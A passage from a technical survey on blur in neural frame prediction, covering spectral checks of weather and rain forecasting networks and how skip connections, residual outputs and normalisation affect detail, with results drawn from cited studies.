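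The comparison should cover more than the first step. *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (Kimpara, Bagheri and colleagues, 2026) predicts satellite images of clouds at ten-minute intervals. Over one interval, they note, movement and short-term persistence account for nearly all the variance that the loss captures, so training did little to make the network use its other inputs. They report skill as one minus the ratio of the network's absolute error to the error of always predicting each pixel's average. Their best network scored more than 0.1 above copying the last image at most lead times, but it fell behind a physics-based model after about six hours.

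### Step 2: train the network to reproduce its last input

The second check removes uncertainty by training the network to output the last input frame instead of the future frame, with the same architecture, loss and training procedure. The input now contains the answer, so the lowest possible error is zero, and the amplitude ratio and coherence should both be 1 at every wavenumber. Any remaining blur comes from the network or its training. In an early example, Srivastava and colleagues' network produced blurry reconstructions of its 16 input frames.

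The scale at which the amplitude ratio starts to fall is a clue to the cause. An encoder that shrinks the picture has to store fine detail in the channels of a coarse grid. In the rain network described earlier, each cell of the coarsest grid covers 128 × 128 pixels. Without skip connections, such a network would probably reproduce the broad rain areas but lose the individual showers.

Some networks pass this test too easily. A network with a residual output can copy the last frame exactly by outputting zero, and skip connections can have nearly the same effect. A harder target is the last frame shifted sideways by a fixed number of pixels. The network then has to move the detail, but there is still no uncertainty except in a strip at the edge where new content would enter. A good result shows that the network can carry and shift detail, but not that it can predict where real showers or limbs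 will go.

Blur can also come from the training frames. Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues point out that the sharpness of the output depends directly on the sharpness of the data, and that using a sharper source can be an efficient remedy. Comparing the spectrum of the prepared training frames with that of the original recordings shows what resizing and filtering have removed.

Retraining a weather network the size of GraphCast for this purpose takes about one GPU-year (one graphics processor running for a year), according to Subich and colleagues. Checking the first step of a forecast needs less computing. GraphCast significantly smooths fine scales even after one six-hour step. That smoothing comes from both the network's own loss of detail and real uncertainty over the six hours, so it gives an upper limit on the network's share.

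### Step 3: compare the amplitude ratio with the coherence

At a single wavenumber, the previous section's formula gives a squared error of $(A-C)^2 + 1 - C^2$, relative to the power of the real frame. This error is smallest when the amplitude ratio $A$ equals the coherence $C$. If a network's blur comes only from averaging, the two should therefore be nearly equal, while any additional smoothing lowers the amplitude ratio. The table gives four cases.

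| Amplitude ratio | Coherence | Error | Lowest error at this coherence | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.64 | Averaging over futures |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.64 | Smoothing beyond averaging |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 | Realistic strength, at the cost of a higher error |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.91 | Averaging, possibly over futures that a better network could tell apart |

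With a coherence of 0.6 and an amplitude ratio of 0.4, the network has lost a third of the amplitude it should have kept, but its error is only 6% above the minimum, so total error would barely reveal the problem. The network itself could be losing detail, or the cause could be a rollout or training aimed at longer lead times than the one being tested.

An amplitude ratio above the coherence is normal for a model trained with a loss other than squared error, or for one that generates a single possible future. In a model trained on squared error, it suggests noise or training that has not converged.

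Blur may be avoidable even when the amplitude ratio equals the coherence. A weak network can predict a given scale badly and damp it to match, which leaves both values low. Subich and colleagues observe that conventional networks learn to smooth fine scales faster than they learn to predict them. Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues also stress that blur reflects a network's total uncertainty, which includes its own errors as well as the unpredictability of the weather. To separate these two sources, researchers can train a larger network, or the same network with more data or more input variables. If the coherence rises, some of the uncertainty came from the original network.

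Both quantities should be computed over many forecasts, because the equality holds on average and a single frame can depart from it by chance. It is also best to subtract the long-term average first. Otherwise fixed features, such as the temperature contrast between the equator and the poles, raise the coherence regardless of the network's skill.

### Step 4: separate lead time from the number of steps

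Small losses compound over a rollout. Suppose each six-hour step removes 2% of the amplitude at some wavenumber and nothing restores it. After five days (20 steps), 67% of the amplitude and 45% of the power remain. After ten days, 45% and 20% remain. In real forecasts, large weather systems also produce new fine detail, so the decline may be less regular.

A plot of spectra by lead time can't show whether repeated steps add blur, because the future also becomes less certain as lead time grows. The comparison has to hold lead time fixed and vary the number of steps, for example by forecasting 24 hours ahead with four six-hour steps of one network and with a single step of another that has the same architecture and training data. The future is equally uncertain in both cases, so if the four-step forecast has an amplitude ratio further below its coherence, the rollout is adding blur. Existing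 models rarely allow such a controlled comparison. Pangu-Weather reaches day five in five steps of its 24-hour network and GraphCast takes 20 steps, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

The number of forecast steps used in training also affects blur. In the later part of the training run described in the previous section, Subich and colleagues lengthened the rollouts for their coarser GraphCast by one six-hour step every 1,000 batches until they reached 72 hours. Smoothing at the longer lead times increased as the rollouts grew. This is expected from the theory, because the loss now includes errors at 72 hours, where the best single map is smoother.

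*WP-MIP* (2026), a comparison of AI, physics-based and hybrid models, supports the same conclusion. At day ten, in winds near the height of the jet stream, the German weather service's network AICON was the most active of the AI models across a broad range of scales. The comparison attributes this primarily to training without rollouts, and also to a grid twice as fine as the others' and more detailed training data. Because AICON differed in all three ways at once, the comparison can't separate their effects. AICON takes 80 three-hour steps to reach day ten, twice as many as a six-hour network, so a long rollout at forecast time doesn't have to flatten the fine scales.

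### Ten weather networks on the same dates

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of how the loss affects blur. The team ran ten AI weather models from the same 30 start dates, spread over all four seasons, and compared the forecasts with ERA5. Seven of the models were trained on squared error: AIFS, Aurora, FengWu, FuXi, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and SFNO. Two, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS, were trained on versions of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which rewards an ensemble for being close to the truth and for having the right spread. The tenth, Atlas, is a diffusion model, which generates a forecast by gradually removing noise.

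For the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard variable about 5.5 km up, the power ratio on day one stayed close to 1 out to about wavenumber 150. By day five it fell below 0.5 near wavenumber 80, a wavelength of roughly 500 km, and by day 15 it did so near wavenumber 30, or about 1,300 km. All seven models trained on squared error lost fine-scale power in this way despite their very different architectures, while the three trained with other losses kept it.

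This is good evidence that the loss matters more than the architecture, but it doesn't isolate the loss because, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge, the models also differed in training data, step length and rollout schedule. They interpret the missing power as variance that can't be predicted from the starting state, and support this by showing that the deficit spreads to larger scales as lead time increases. But smoothing that built up over a rollout would spread similarly, so distinguishing the two explanations would take the comparison with coherence in step 3.

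The group also scored each model's wind spectrum at 500 hPa with a spectral fidelity index, based on the average absolute logarithm of the ratio between the model's power and the real power over wavenumbers 1 to 200. The table converts this index into the typical factor by which a model's power was too high or too low. The last column gives effective resolution, which the group defines as the highest wavenumber, up to 300, at which the model still had at least half the real power.

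| Model | Training loss | Typical factor by which power was wrong, day 5 | Effective resolution (wavenumber), day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | CRPS | 1.1 | 300 |
| AIFS-ENS | CRPS | 1.3 | 293 |
| Atlas | Diffusion | 1.3 | 300 |
| Aurora | Squared error | 2.5 | 293 |
| FuXi | Squared error | 4.1 | 300 |
| SFNO | Squared error | 4.4 | 55 |
| Pangu-Weather | Squared error | 4.7 | 284 |
| GraphCast | Squared error | 5.9 | 273 |
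| AIFS | Squared error | 6.5 | 112 |
| FengWu | Squared error | 21 | 15 |

Unlike the typical factor, the effective resolution doesn't separate the models by loss. Garg and colleagues' limit for GraphCast, wavenumber 273, corresponds to about 150 km, whereas Subich and colleagues found 1,250 km for the same lead time. Subich and colleagues marked the point where power first fell too low. Garg and colleagues took the last wavenumber above the threshold, so a curve that sinks and then climbs back can still get a high score. The two groups also used different thresholds, variables and reference data.

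Excess power can make the measure completely misleading. At day 15, FengWu reached the maximum effective resolution of 300 because its inflated spectrum stayed above half the real power everywhere, even though its power was typically wrong by a factor of about 70. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and advise caution with the day-15 values.

Atlas and Pangu-Weather complicate the pattern in which models trained on squared error give smooth forecasts and the alternatives give accurate ones. Atlas had too much fine-scale power, and the excess grew with lead time. The account of Pangu-Weather is contradictory. In one passage its power ratio is below 1 beyond wavenumber 150 on day one, but in another it has excess power at high wavenumbers on the same day. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) examined winds at 500 hPa and found that Pangu-Weather and GraphCast both lost fine-scale energy over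 time, while FuXi had an excess, possibly from artificial noise between neighbouring grid points.

Different studies can also reach different conclusions about the same generative model. In *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of forecasts for the South Asian monsoon, Google DeepMind's diffusion model GenCast matched the energy spectrum of ERA5 almost exactly, while nearly all the other models fell short even at short lead times. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) measured how each model's spectrum changed from its own starting state and found extra energy at the smallest scales in GenCast and AIFS-ENS. The paper suggests that this extra energy may be unrealistic and may come from the random noise the two models use, which is independent from point to point. A forecast's spectrum can lie close to ERA5's on a logarithmic plot even if the forecast has gained energy since it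 started.

A correct spectrum for each variable also does not guarantee that the variables fit together. Away from the equator, for example, large-scale winds should roughly follow the pressure pattern. Garg and colleagues combined four such relationships into a score from 0 to 1, on which ERA5 itself gets about 0.55 because the real atmosphere is never perfectly balanced. Atlas dropped to about 0.40 by day 15 despite its realistic power, while Pangu-Weather stayed at about 0.63. Across the ten models, the balance score and the spectral fidelity index had a correlation of −0.86. A smooth forecast can therefore score as more balanced than the real weather.

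### Noise and smoothing in cloud forecasts

Kimpara and colleagues used spectra to examine rollouts with much shorter steps, using images that the GOES-East satellite takes of the Americas and neighbouring oceans every ten minutes. The study area covers about a fifth of the Earth's surface on a grid of roughly 11 km. They trained two versions of the same network on squared error, one step at a time. One received only satellite images, and the other also received ERA5 maps of wind, temperature and humidity. These maps covered the hours being forecast and would not be available in real use, so the group describes its estimate of their benefit as slightly optimistic.

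The tests covered June and July 2025, with cloud-top temperature as the main variable. At scales above 1,000 km, both networks had almost exactly the same power as the real images. Smoothing became significant below 100 km and was greater after three hours (18 steps) than after one. The group attributes this increase to smoothing that compounds over the rollout. The physics-based model used for comparison had nearly the same spectrum at both times. During the first hour, the network with weather maps kept about as much power as the physics-based model at scales above 20 km, but by three hours its effective resolution was coarser.

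The network without weather maps smoothed more at every lead time, as expected if it was less certain about the future. But it also added noise at scales of around 50 km. This noise produced a peak in its spectrum that was visible after one hour and large after three, and it appeared in the pictures as wave-like cloud patterns absent from the satellite images. The same effects appeared when the group varied the training but kept the step length and architecture. A measure of total sharpness could have missed much of this, because the added noise would partly offset the lost detail.

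Training on several steps at once is the usual remedy for such noise. A network trained only on single steps never receives its own imperfect output as input, so training does not penalize small artefacts for growing when predictions are fed back in. Multi-step training does. It also adds later frames to the loss, and because their conditional means are smoother, this reduces noise but increases blur.

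Kimpara and colleagues did not use multi-step training for either network because they wanted to represent fast processes such as growing thunderstorms. Their forecasts kept the structure of these storms for two to three hours. The choice probably also contributed to the weaker results at longer lead times, because a network trained on ten-minute steps could reduce its training error only slightly by using the weather maps, which matter most once the last satellite image is no longer very informative.

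## Skip connections and residual outputs

If a network cannot sharply reproduce the last frame it was given, it is losing detail between input and output, and the simplest fix is to give that detail a shorter path. A skip connection carries features from an early layer directly to a later one. A network with a residual output predicts only the change since the last observed frame, then adds that change to the frame. Both methods add little computation, and many frame predictors use them together, but they only fix blur that the network itself causes.

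### How pooling loses a shower's position

Suppose one pixel in a 2 × 2 block of a rain map has 8 mm of rain and the other three have none. Max pooling keeps only the largest value, so the block becomes a single 8, whichever pixel the rain was in. When Agrawal and colleagues' decoder enlarges the grid again, it copies that value into all four pixels, which would quadruple the rain. Later convolutions can correct the total but can't recover the rain's position. If the four positions are equally common, the output with the lowest squared error is 2 mm in each pixel. This is the same averaging as for the bright dot, except that here the input included the rain's position.

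Extra channels can preserve the position. Four channels, one for each pixel of the block, would keep everything, but the number of channels would have to quadruple with every halving of the grid. Designers usually only double it. Choi and Bajić (2019), in *Deep Frame Prediction for Video Coding*, describe a network that predicts video frames to help compress them. Its input has eight numbers per pixel, from two frames with three colour channels and one time channel each. After four halvings, the network has 512 channels on a grid with 1/256 as many cells, or two numbers per original pixel. Agrawal and colleagues' rain network, with seven halvings, would need 16,384 channels on its coarsest grid to keep even one number per original pixel.

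### How skip connections return it

The U-Net, which Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox published in 2015 for analysing medical images, links each encoder stage to the decoder stage with the same grid size. If $E_\ell$ is the encoder's map at one grid size and $D_{\ell+1}$ is the decoder's map at the next coarser size, the decoder computes

$$D_\ell = \mathrm{Conv}\big(\big[\,\mathrm{Up}(D_{\ell+1}),\; E_\ell\,\big]\big).$$

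Here $\mathrm{Up}$ doubles the grid, the square brackets stack the two sets of channels, and $\mathrm{Conv}$ applies one or more convolutions to the stack. Some networks add the two maps instead. In the rain example, the enlarged coarse map has an 8 in all four pixels, and $E_\ell$ shows which of them had the rain. A convolution that receives both can put the 8 in one pixel and zeros in the others. The decoder still needs the coarse path for the movement of the rain system as a whole.

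Skip connections mainly increase memory use, because the network has to keep the encoder's large maps until the decoder uses them. Stacking these maps with the decoder's own also gives the decoder's convolutions more channels to process.

Several recent experiments removed skip connections from networks whose input nearly determines the right output. *AI4Plasma I* (2026) describes a U-Net that replaces a physics simulation of a plasma chamber. Removing its skip connections increased the error whether it was trained on 25, 200 or 780 cases. *Low-Cost Deep Learning for Automated Keyframe Interpolation in Sprite Animation* (2026) describes a network that draws the missing frames between two given frames of a cartoon figure. Without skip connections, its perceptual error rose 54%, from 0.258 to 0.398. Removing pooling also raised the error, by 24%, so simply not shrinking the grid does not solve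 the problem.

More skip connections are not always better. *CORGI* (2025) tested the skip connection at each level separately in a network that simulates fluids. The one at the coarsest grid helped most, and the one at the finest grid made the results worse. Training and running times hardly changed. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that some popular image networks have no skip connections, because their value depends on how much fine detail the task needs.

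A skip connection can only carry detail that the encoder holds at that level. Many weather networks first move the data to a coarser grid, which removes the finest detail before the first skip connection. Zhdanov, Lucic and colleagues (2026), in *(Sparse) Attention to the Details*, tested this with Mosaic, a weather U-Net that produces ensemble forecasts. They compared the normal version, which processes the data at close to full resolution before shrinking the grid, with an otherwise identical version that started on a grid half as fine. The coarser version's 24-hour forecasts had slightly too much power at the finest scales, 1.02 times the real amount compared with 0.97 for the normal version. They attribute this to aliasing, in which waves too fine for a grid show up as false coarser waves. The decoder then turns these into false fine detail, so a coarse first step can produce noise as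 well as blur.

### How a residual output works

Skip connections deliver features to layers that still have to turn them into a picture. A residual output works on the picture itself. The network computes a map of changes $\Delta$, and the last step adds it to the last frame:

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = x_t + \Delta(x_{t-n}, \dots, x_t).$$

If $\Delta$ is zero everywhere, the output is an exact copy of $x_t$, including all the texture of a static background. In a rollout, once the observed frames run out, $\Delta$ is added to the last predicted frame instead.

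Residual outputs help more when successive frames are more similar. At a correlation of 0.9, copying the last frame gives a fifth of the squared error of always predicting the long-term average, so a residual network whose first outputs are close to zero starts training with a lower error. Below a correlation of 0.5, the last frame is a worse starting point than the average.

### The best frame stays the same

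Under squared error, the best change is the conditional mean of the change. Since $x_t$ is part of the observed frames $X$, it is a fixed number for each pixel, and

$$x_t + \mathbb{E}[y_{t+1} - x_t \mid X] = \mathbb{E}[y_{t+1} \mid X].$$

Adding a predicted change to the last frame should give the same blurred result as predicting the next frame directly. Suppose a dot of brightness 1 on a black background will jump from its present pixel to one of four neighbours with equal probability. The change that minimises expected squared error is −1 at the old position and +0.25 at each neighbour, so the predicted frame still shows four faint dots.

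Skip connections, like any other change of architecture, do not alter the prediction that minimises the loss. They can bring a network's output closer to that prediction, which raises the amplitude ratio towards the coherence. The coherence may also rise if the detail carried by the skip connections helps the network predict motion.

Weather networks provide some evidence that the remaining blur comes from the loss function. The ten models that Garg and colleagues compared still had nearly full power in 500 hPa height on day one, so the networks can represent fine detail. Height is a smooth variable, however, and results for surface wind were worse. In Zhdanov and colleagues' comparison at 24 hours, two deterministic networks had only 0.24 and 0.47 of the real power in 10-metre wind at the finest scale. That test can't separate detail lost by the networks themselves from detail lost by averaging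 over possible futures.

### Nowcasting-Nets: residual outputs for satellite rain maps

In *Nowcasting-Nets*, Ehsani, Zarei and colleagues (2021) tested residual outputs on IMERG, a NASA product that combines data from many satellites into half-hourly rain maps with grid cells about 11 km wide. The fastest version of IMERG appears about four hours after the observations, too late for a flash-flood warning, but a good forecast 4.5 hours ahead would make up for the delay.

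The group trained five networks on maps of the eastern United States. Each takes nine half-hourly maps and predicts the next three, at lead times of 30, 60 and 90 minutes. The first network is convolutional and resembles a U-Net. The second adds the last observed map to each of its outputs. The third has two branches, one with this addition and one without, and averages their outputs. The fourth uses ConvLSTM layers, and the fifth is the same recurrent network with a residual output.

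Ehsani and colleagues call their added residual output a skip connection, which makes their results easy to misread. The base convolutional network already has encoder-to-decoder links, so the comparison measures the effect of adding a residual output to a U-Net, not the value of those links.

The test set contained 533 rain events from summer and winter. In the table, R² is one minus the squared error divided by the variance of the observed rain, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the forecast is no better than predicting the average. Bias is the ratio of forecast to observed rain, so its ideal value is also 1.

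| Method | R² at 30, 60 and 90 minutes | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, residual output | 0.665, 0.514, 0.377 | Above 1 |
| Convolutional, two branches | 0.637, 0.515, 0.396 | Slightly below 1 |
| Convolutional | 0.436 on average | About 1.25 |
| Recurrent | 0.248 on average | 1.97, 2.00, 1.99 |
| Recurrent, residual output | Among the lowest, with persistence | 0.95, 0.89, 0.83 |
| Persistence (copying the last map) | Among the lowest | 0.98 on average |

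The residual output raised the convolutional network's average R² from 0.436 to 0.52, but gave little or no advantage at 90 minutes. The base network's squared error was 0.762 at 30 and 60 minutes and 0.942 at 90, which implies an R² of about 0.35 at 90 minutes, just below the residual version's 0.377. However, Ehsani and colleagues describe the base network's scores as stable across the three lead times, which would put it ahead of the residual version at 90 minutes.

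The advantage probably fades because the last map soon stops being a good starting point. Persistence, which uses the last map as the forecast, had squared errors of 0.891, 1.442 and 1.905, or R² values of roughly 0.4, 0 and −0.3. By 90 minutes, it was a worse forecast than the average rain rate.

The last map already contained about the right amount of rain, so adding it to the output was enough to bring the recurrent network's bias down from about 2 to between 0.95 and 0.83. But in squared error and R², the residual recurrent network did no better than persistence. Ehsani and colleagues suspect that the addition interferes with the memory of the ConvLSTM cells. Alternatively, the network may have learned to predict changes close to zero, which would give the same scores. The plain recurrent network's bias is also puzzling. The network forecast about twice the observed rain on average over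 the test set, but only about half of it in the two storms that the group examined closely at these lead times.

The group used rollouts of three passes to forecast 4.5 hours ahead. The convolutional network with a residual output was the best overall and clearly outperformed the two-branch version after the seventh half-hour step, although it increasingly overestimated the rain. In one decaying storm system, it followed the changes in shape, intensity and movement relatively well, but at longer lead times its maps "become smooth and lose details". In another case study, the base and two-branch networks had a different fault, spreading light rain over wide areas.

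The paper reports no measure of sharpness, so it is unknown how much sharper the residual output made the maps. Its scores are squared error, bias, R², correlation and four measures of whether the predicted rain fell in the right places. Ehsani and colleagues used both batch normalisation and skip connections to reduce blur, but still list it as an unresolved problem.

The paper also gives its percentage gains in conflicting order. According to the abstract, the best network reduced squared error by 25%, 28% and 46% compared with persistence, linear regression and a random forest, in that order. The results section gives 46%, 28% and 25% for the same comparisons. The second order must be right about persistence, because persistence had an average squared error of 1.41, while even the base convolutional network averaged 0.82, which is 42% lower, and the residual version did better than that.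 The conclusion repeats the figures in the second order but applies them to bias instead of squared error.

### Robot arms, people and streets

In *High Fidelity Video Prediction with Large Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, a study mainly about network size, Villegas, Pathak and colleagues (2019) also removed the skip connections between encoder and decoder. They did this in a convolutional encoder-decoder, a deterministic recurrent network and a recurrent network that can generate several futures, all trained with absolute error on 64 × 64 pixel videos. In the versions with skip connections, the decoder receives features from the last observed frame at every prediction step, so the detail they carry becomes more out of date as the network predicts further ahead.

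In videos of a robot arm picking up towels, skip connections improved FVD, which compares whole clips, and the scores for individual frames at all 18 predicted steps. The network could copy the pixels that stayed still and mainly had to predict the arm and the towels.

In videos of people moving around a room, skip connections greatly improved the frame scores of all three networks, but clearly improved FVD only for the convolutional one. Much of the gain in frame scores probably came from the background, since the people take up a small part of each picture and copying the last frame beat every network on these scores, including those with skip connections.

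The third set consists of street scenes filmed from a moving car, where almost every pixel changes. The skip connections improved the FVD of both recurrent networks, but their advantage in the frame scores shrank with lead time because a connection from the last observed frame can't supply the texture of scenery that comes into view later.

### Detail that has to move

An ordinary skip connection passes each feature to the same position in the decoder. If a car has moved 20 pixels to the right, the sharp features of its edges arrive 20 pixels too far to the left, and the decoder's convolutions have to shift them. One 3 × 3 convolution can move a feature by at most one cell. Skip connections on coarser grids can handle larger movements, because each cell covers more pixels, but they carry less detail.

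Ditria and Drummond (2023), in *Long-Term Prediction of Natural Video Sequences with Robust Video Predictors*, replaced the ordinary link with attention, which lets every position in the decoder draw on every position in the encoder's map. In its usual form, the feature that arrives at position $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}.$$

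The network computes the query $q_i$ from the decoder's features, and the key $k_j$ and value $v_j$ from the encoder's. The length of the query is $d$. A query that closely matches the key at the car's old position brings the car's features to its new position. If it is uncertain where the content came from, the weights spread over several positions and average their features, so blur can return.

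The networks were trained on street scenes with a loss that compares features as well as pixels, and tested on footage from a different set of drives. The attention link was worse than an ordinary link for the next frame, with a PSNR of 24.1 compared with 25.8. It was better over rollouts, where it lowered FVD from 448 to 371 over ten steps and from 2,258 to 1,804 over 50. Having a link mattered more than which kind it was, since networks without one, trained with similar losses, had an FVD of 1,001 or more over ten steps.

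Choi and Bajić's network moves the pixels directly. For each output pixel, it computes a horizontal and a vertical filter, each 51 values long, for each of the two input frames. The filters select and combine pixels from a 51 × 51 neighbourhood, so they can move content by up to 25 pixels. The network also has extra skip connections from its first merged layer to the layers that compute the filters. Removing these lowered PSNR by about 0.5 decibels, so squared error was about 11% lower with them than without. Both versions kept the ordinary U-Net skip connections.

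Residual outputs can also follow moving objects if the addition isn't done on the pixels. Villar-Corrales, Wahdan and Behnke (2023), in *Object-Centric Video Prediction via Decoupling of Object Dynamics and Interactions*, split each frame into objects and describe each object with a list of numbers. Their network predicts how each list changes, adds the change to the current list, and draws the next frame from the result. They tested the network with and without the addition on computer-generated videos of a ball that hits other shapes.

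| Frames predicted | Residual | PSNR | Structural similarity | Perceptual error (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | No | 31.13 | 0.906 | 0.032 |
| 15 | Yes | 33.10 | 0.932 | 0.025 |
| 25 | No | 29.35 | 0.862 | 0.056 |
| 25 | Yes | 30.93 | 0.891 | 0.041 |

The gain of about 2 decibels over 15 frames means roughly a third less squared error. The gain can't come from copying static pixels, because the addition is never applied to them. Villar-Corrales and colleagues attribute it to predictions that are more consistent over time. Collisions like these are much more predictable than street traffic or rain.

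### Does the network just copy?

Some designers leave out skip connections because these connections make it too easy to copy past frames. Ye and Bilodeau (2022), in *Video Prediction by Efficient Transformers*, first train an encoder and decoder to reproduce single frames, then train a separate network to predict the encoder's features for future frames. They argue that with skip connections from past frames, the network would tend to ignore future changes. Their preliminary attempts to train all three parts together failed.

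There is good reason to avoid skip connections in a two-stage design. A decoder that learns to reproduce frames with their help can rely on them for much of the picture, so the features that the second network predicts may have little influence on the output. The objection is weaker in general. Villegas and colleagues trained all parts of their networks together, and skip connections usually helped, even in street scenes where copying works badly. The clearest warning comes from the residual recurrent network in *Nowcasting-Nets*, which matched persistence (repeating the last frame) on several scores.

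Sharpness scores can't detect copying, because a copied frame is as sharp as a real one. LPIPS can also favor a copy, even though it contains no motion. *SmolWAM* (2026) describes a model that controls a robot arm and predicts what its camera will see. Its forecasts 16 steps ahead had 24% lower error than a copy of the current frame, measured on the model's internal features, and they estimated motion better. But the predicted images were blurred, and their LPIPS was worse than the copy's (0.128 compared with 0.115).

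A better check is to compare the prediction with a copied frame only on the pixels that changed. Coherence is also useful, because a copied frame's coherence falls as the picture moves.

### Noise from residual outputs

A residual output has to erase old detail as well as add new detail. If a patch of texture has moved away, $\Delta$ must contain its exact negative at the old position, and any texture it fails to cancel remains visible in the prediction. A network without a residual output must instead generate all the detail itself, and it tends to leave some out.

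*SciVid* (2025) compares the two approaches using a large network pretrained on ordinary video. The network was trained further to forecast weather, either as complete maps or as changes from the last map. The table gives the errors (lower is better).

| Training steps | Output | Geopotential at 500 hPa (m²/s²) | Temperature at 850 hPa (K) | Humidity at 700 hPa (g/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Complete map | 571 | 2.78 | 1.52 |
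| 10,000 | Residual | 539 | 2.65 | 1.49 |
| 40,000 | Complete map | 563 | 2.67 | 1.45 |
| 40,000 | Residual | 540 | 2.64 | 1.48 |

After 10,000 steps, the residual version did better than the complete-map version on all three variables. Longer training hardly improved it, while the complete-map version caught up on temperature and overtook it on humidity. The residual maps contained fine-scale artefacts, especially in humidity, while the complete maps had none but tended to be too smooth. A residual output is therefore most attractive when training must be short.

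Zhdanov and colleagues made the same comparison with Mosaic, which is trained on CRPS rather than squared error. After 24 hours, the residual version had 1.00 times the real power in 10-metre wind at the finest scales, and the version that predicts the complete map had 0.97 times. The residual version's curve rises towards 1.00 only at the very finest scales, and the group interprets the rise as noise, so the ratio closer to 1 is not necessarily the better result.

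They expect such noise to build up over a rollout. After $k$ steps, a residual forecast is the starting frame plus $k$ predicted changes, so the errors in those changes add up:

$$\hat{x}_k = x_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_k.$$

If the errors at each step are independent and nothing corrects them, the typical accumulated error grows with the square root of the number of steps. After a ten-day forecast with 40 six-hour steps, it would be about six times as large as after one step. A network can learn to remove part of this noise because it predicts each change from the current frame, which contains the earlier errors. Mosaic's 24-hour forecast took a single step, so the measured excess shows that noise enters the forecast but doesn't test how it grows.

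## Normalisation and network size

Skip connections help when a network loses detail between its input and its output. Predicted frames can also be unnecessarily blurry because training stopped before the network learned fine patterns, or because the network is too small to represent them. Normalisation layers speed up training, and a larger network has more capacity for detail.

### What a normalisation layer computes

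The numbers that a layer passes on are its activations. As training changes the weights of the earlier layers, the size of these numbers drifts, and the later layers have to keep adjusting to it. Batch normalisation rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread. If $a_{n,c,p}$ is the activation of channel $c$ at position $p$ in example $n$, the layer computes

$$\hat a_{n,c,p}=\frac{a_{n,c,p}-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad b_{n,c,p}=\gamma_c\,\hat a_{n,c,p}+\beta_c .$$

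Here $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the mean and variance of channel $c$ over all positions and all examples in the batch, the group of examples that the network processes together. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The network learns $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$, which give each channel a new spread and mean. During training, the layer also keeps running averages of $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$. It uses these as fixed values afterwards, so that a forecast doesn't depend on the other examples in the batch.

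Layer normalisation takes the mean and variance over the channels of a single example, usually at a single position:

$$\hat a_{n,c,p}=\frac{a_{n,c,p}-\mu_{n,p}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{n,p}^2+\epsilon}} .$$

Like batch normalisation, layer normalisation has a learned gain and offset for each channel, but it does not depend on the batch and works the same way in training and in use. It is common in transformers.

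Both methods are meant to make training stable and fast. *Towards the Spectral bias Alleviation by Normalizations in Coordinate Networks* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier analyses showing that batch normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change and allows a larger learning rate, which means bigger adjustments at each step. Neither formula involves sharpness, so any effect on blur must be indirect, through what the network learns.

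### Coarse patterns come first

Networks tend to learn coarse patterns before fine ones, a tendency known as spectral bias. Cai and colleagues studied it in coordinate networks, which take the position of a pixel as input and output its colour, so that one network stores one picture. They used an approximation that treats training as a linear problem. The training error then splits into independent components, and each one shrinks at its own rate:

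$$e_i(t) = e_i(0)\,e^{-\eta\lambda_i t},$$

where $t$ is the number of training steps, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ a number that depends on the network and its inputs. Components with a small $\lambda_i$ are often the fine detail. If $\lambda$ is 100 times smaller for a fine component than for a coarse one, then by the time the coarse error has fallen to 1% of its initial value, the fine error is still above 95%. A network that stops training at that point gives a blurred picture, although nothing about the picture is uncertain.

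In a plain coordinate network, a few values of $\lambda$ are enormous and most are close to zero. Cai and colleagues prove that batch and layer normalisation greatly reduce the largest value and the spread while hardly changing the mean. Most of the small values therefore rise, and the fine components converge sooner. In their examples, the normalised networks reproduced texture that the plain ones had missed, such as that on a lion's paw.

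A frame predictor probably gains less from normalisation than a coordinate network does. A coordinate network has to build all its texture from pixel positions, whereas a frame predictor receives whole pictures that already contain texture, and often has skip connections to carry it forward. Cai and colleagues also point out that normalisation was already standard in convolutional networks but rare in coordinate networks, so most frame predictors have had this benefit from the start.

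Faster learning can't remove the blur that comes from averaging. When two training examples have identical input frames but different futures, the network gives the same output for both. In the formula above, the difference between the two targets is a component with $\lambda = 0$, so its error never shrinks. Normalisation can change how quickly the output reaches the conditional mean, but not the mean itself. It can therefore reduce blur only where the output has not reached that mean, for example where the network's amplitude ratio is below its coherence.

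### Few direct tests

Ehsani and colleagues used batch normalisation partly to reduce blur in their rain maps, but no two of their five networks differ only in their use of it, so their results can't show whether it helped. They give more conventional reasons in the caption to their network diagram, where they say it is thought to stabilise training and help a network perform well on new data.

Tests that change only the normalisation layer are rare in video prediction, and harder still to find in rain nowcasting. *SimVP* (2022), which describes a video predictor, comes closest. It compares batch normalisation with group normalisation, which splits the channels of each example into groups and rescales each group separately. Group normalisation gave lower squared error. The gain was about as large as that from adding skip connections, and smaller than that from a change to the convolutions.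 All these gains were modest: on maps of city traffic, the squared errors of the ten versions ranged from 41.5 to 44.5 (in hundredths), a spread of about 7%. Because smoothing can lower squared error, the comparison doesn't show whether the frames became sharper.

Two studies of related tasks removed normalisation altogether. One of them, *FastDVDnet* (2019), reports that removing batch normalisation from its video-denoising network lowered output quality by 0.18 decibels on average. That is about 4% more squared error, a small loss in a task where the input frames already show nearly all of the correct output.

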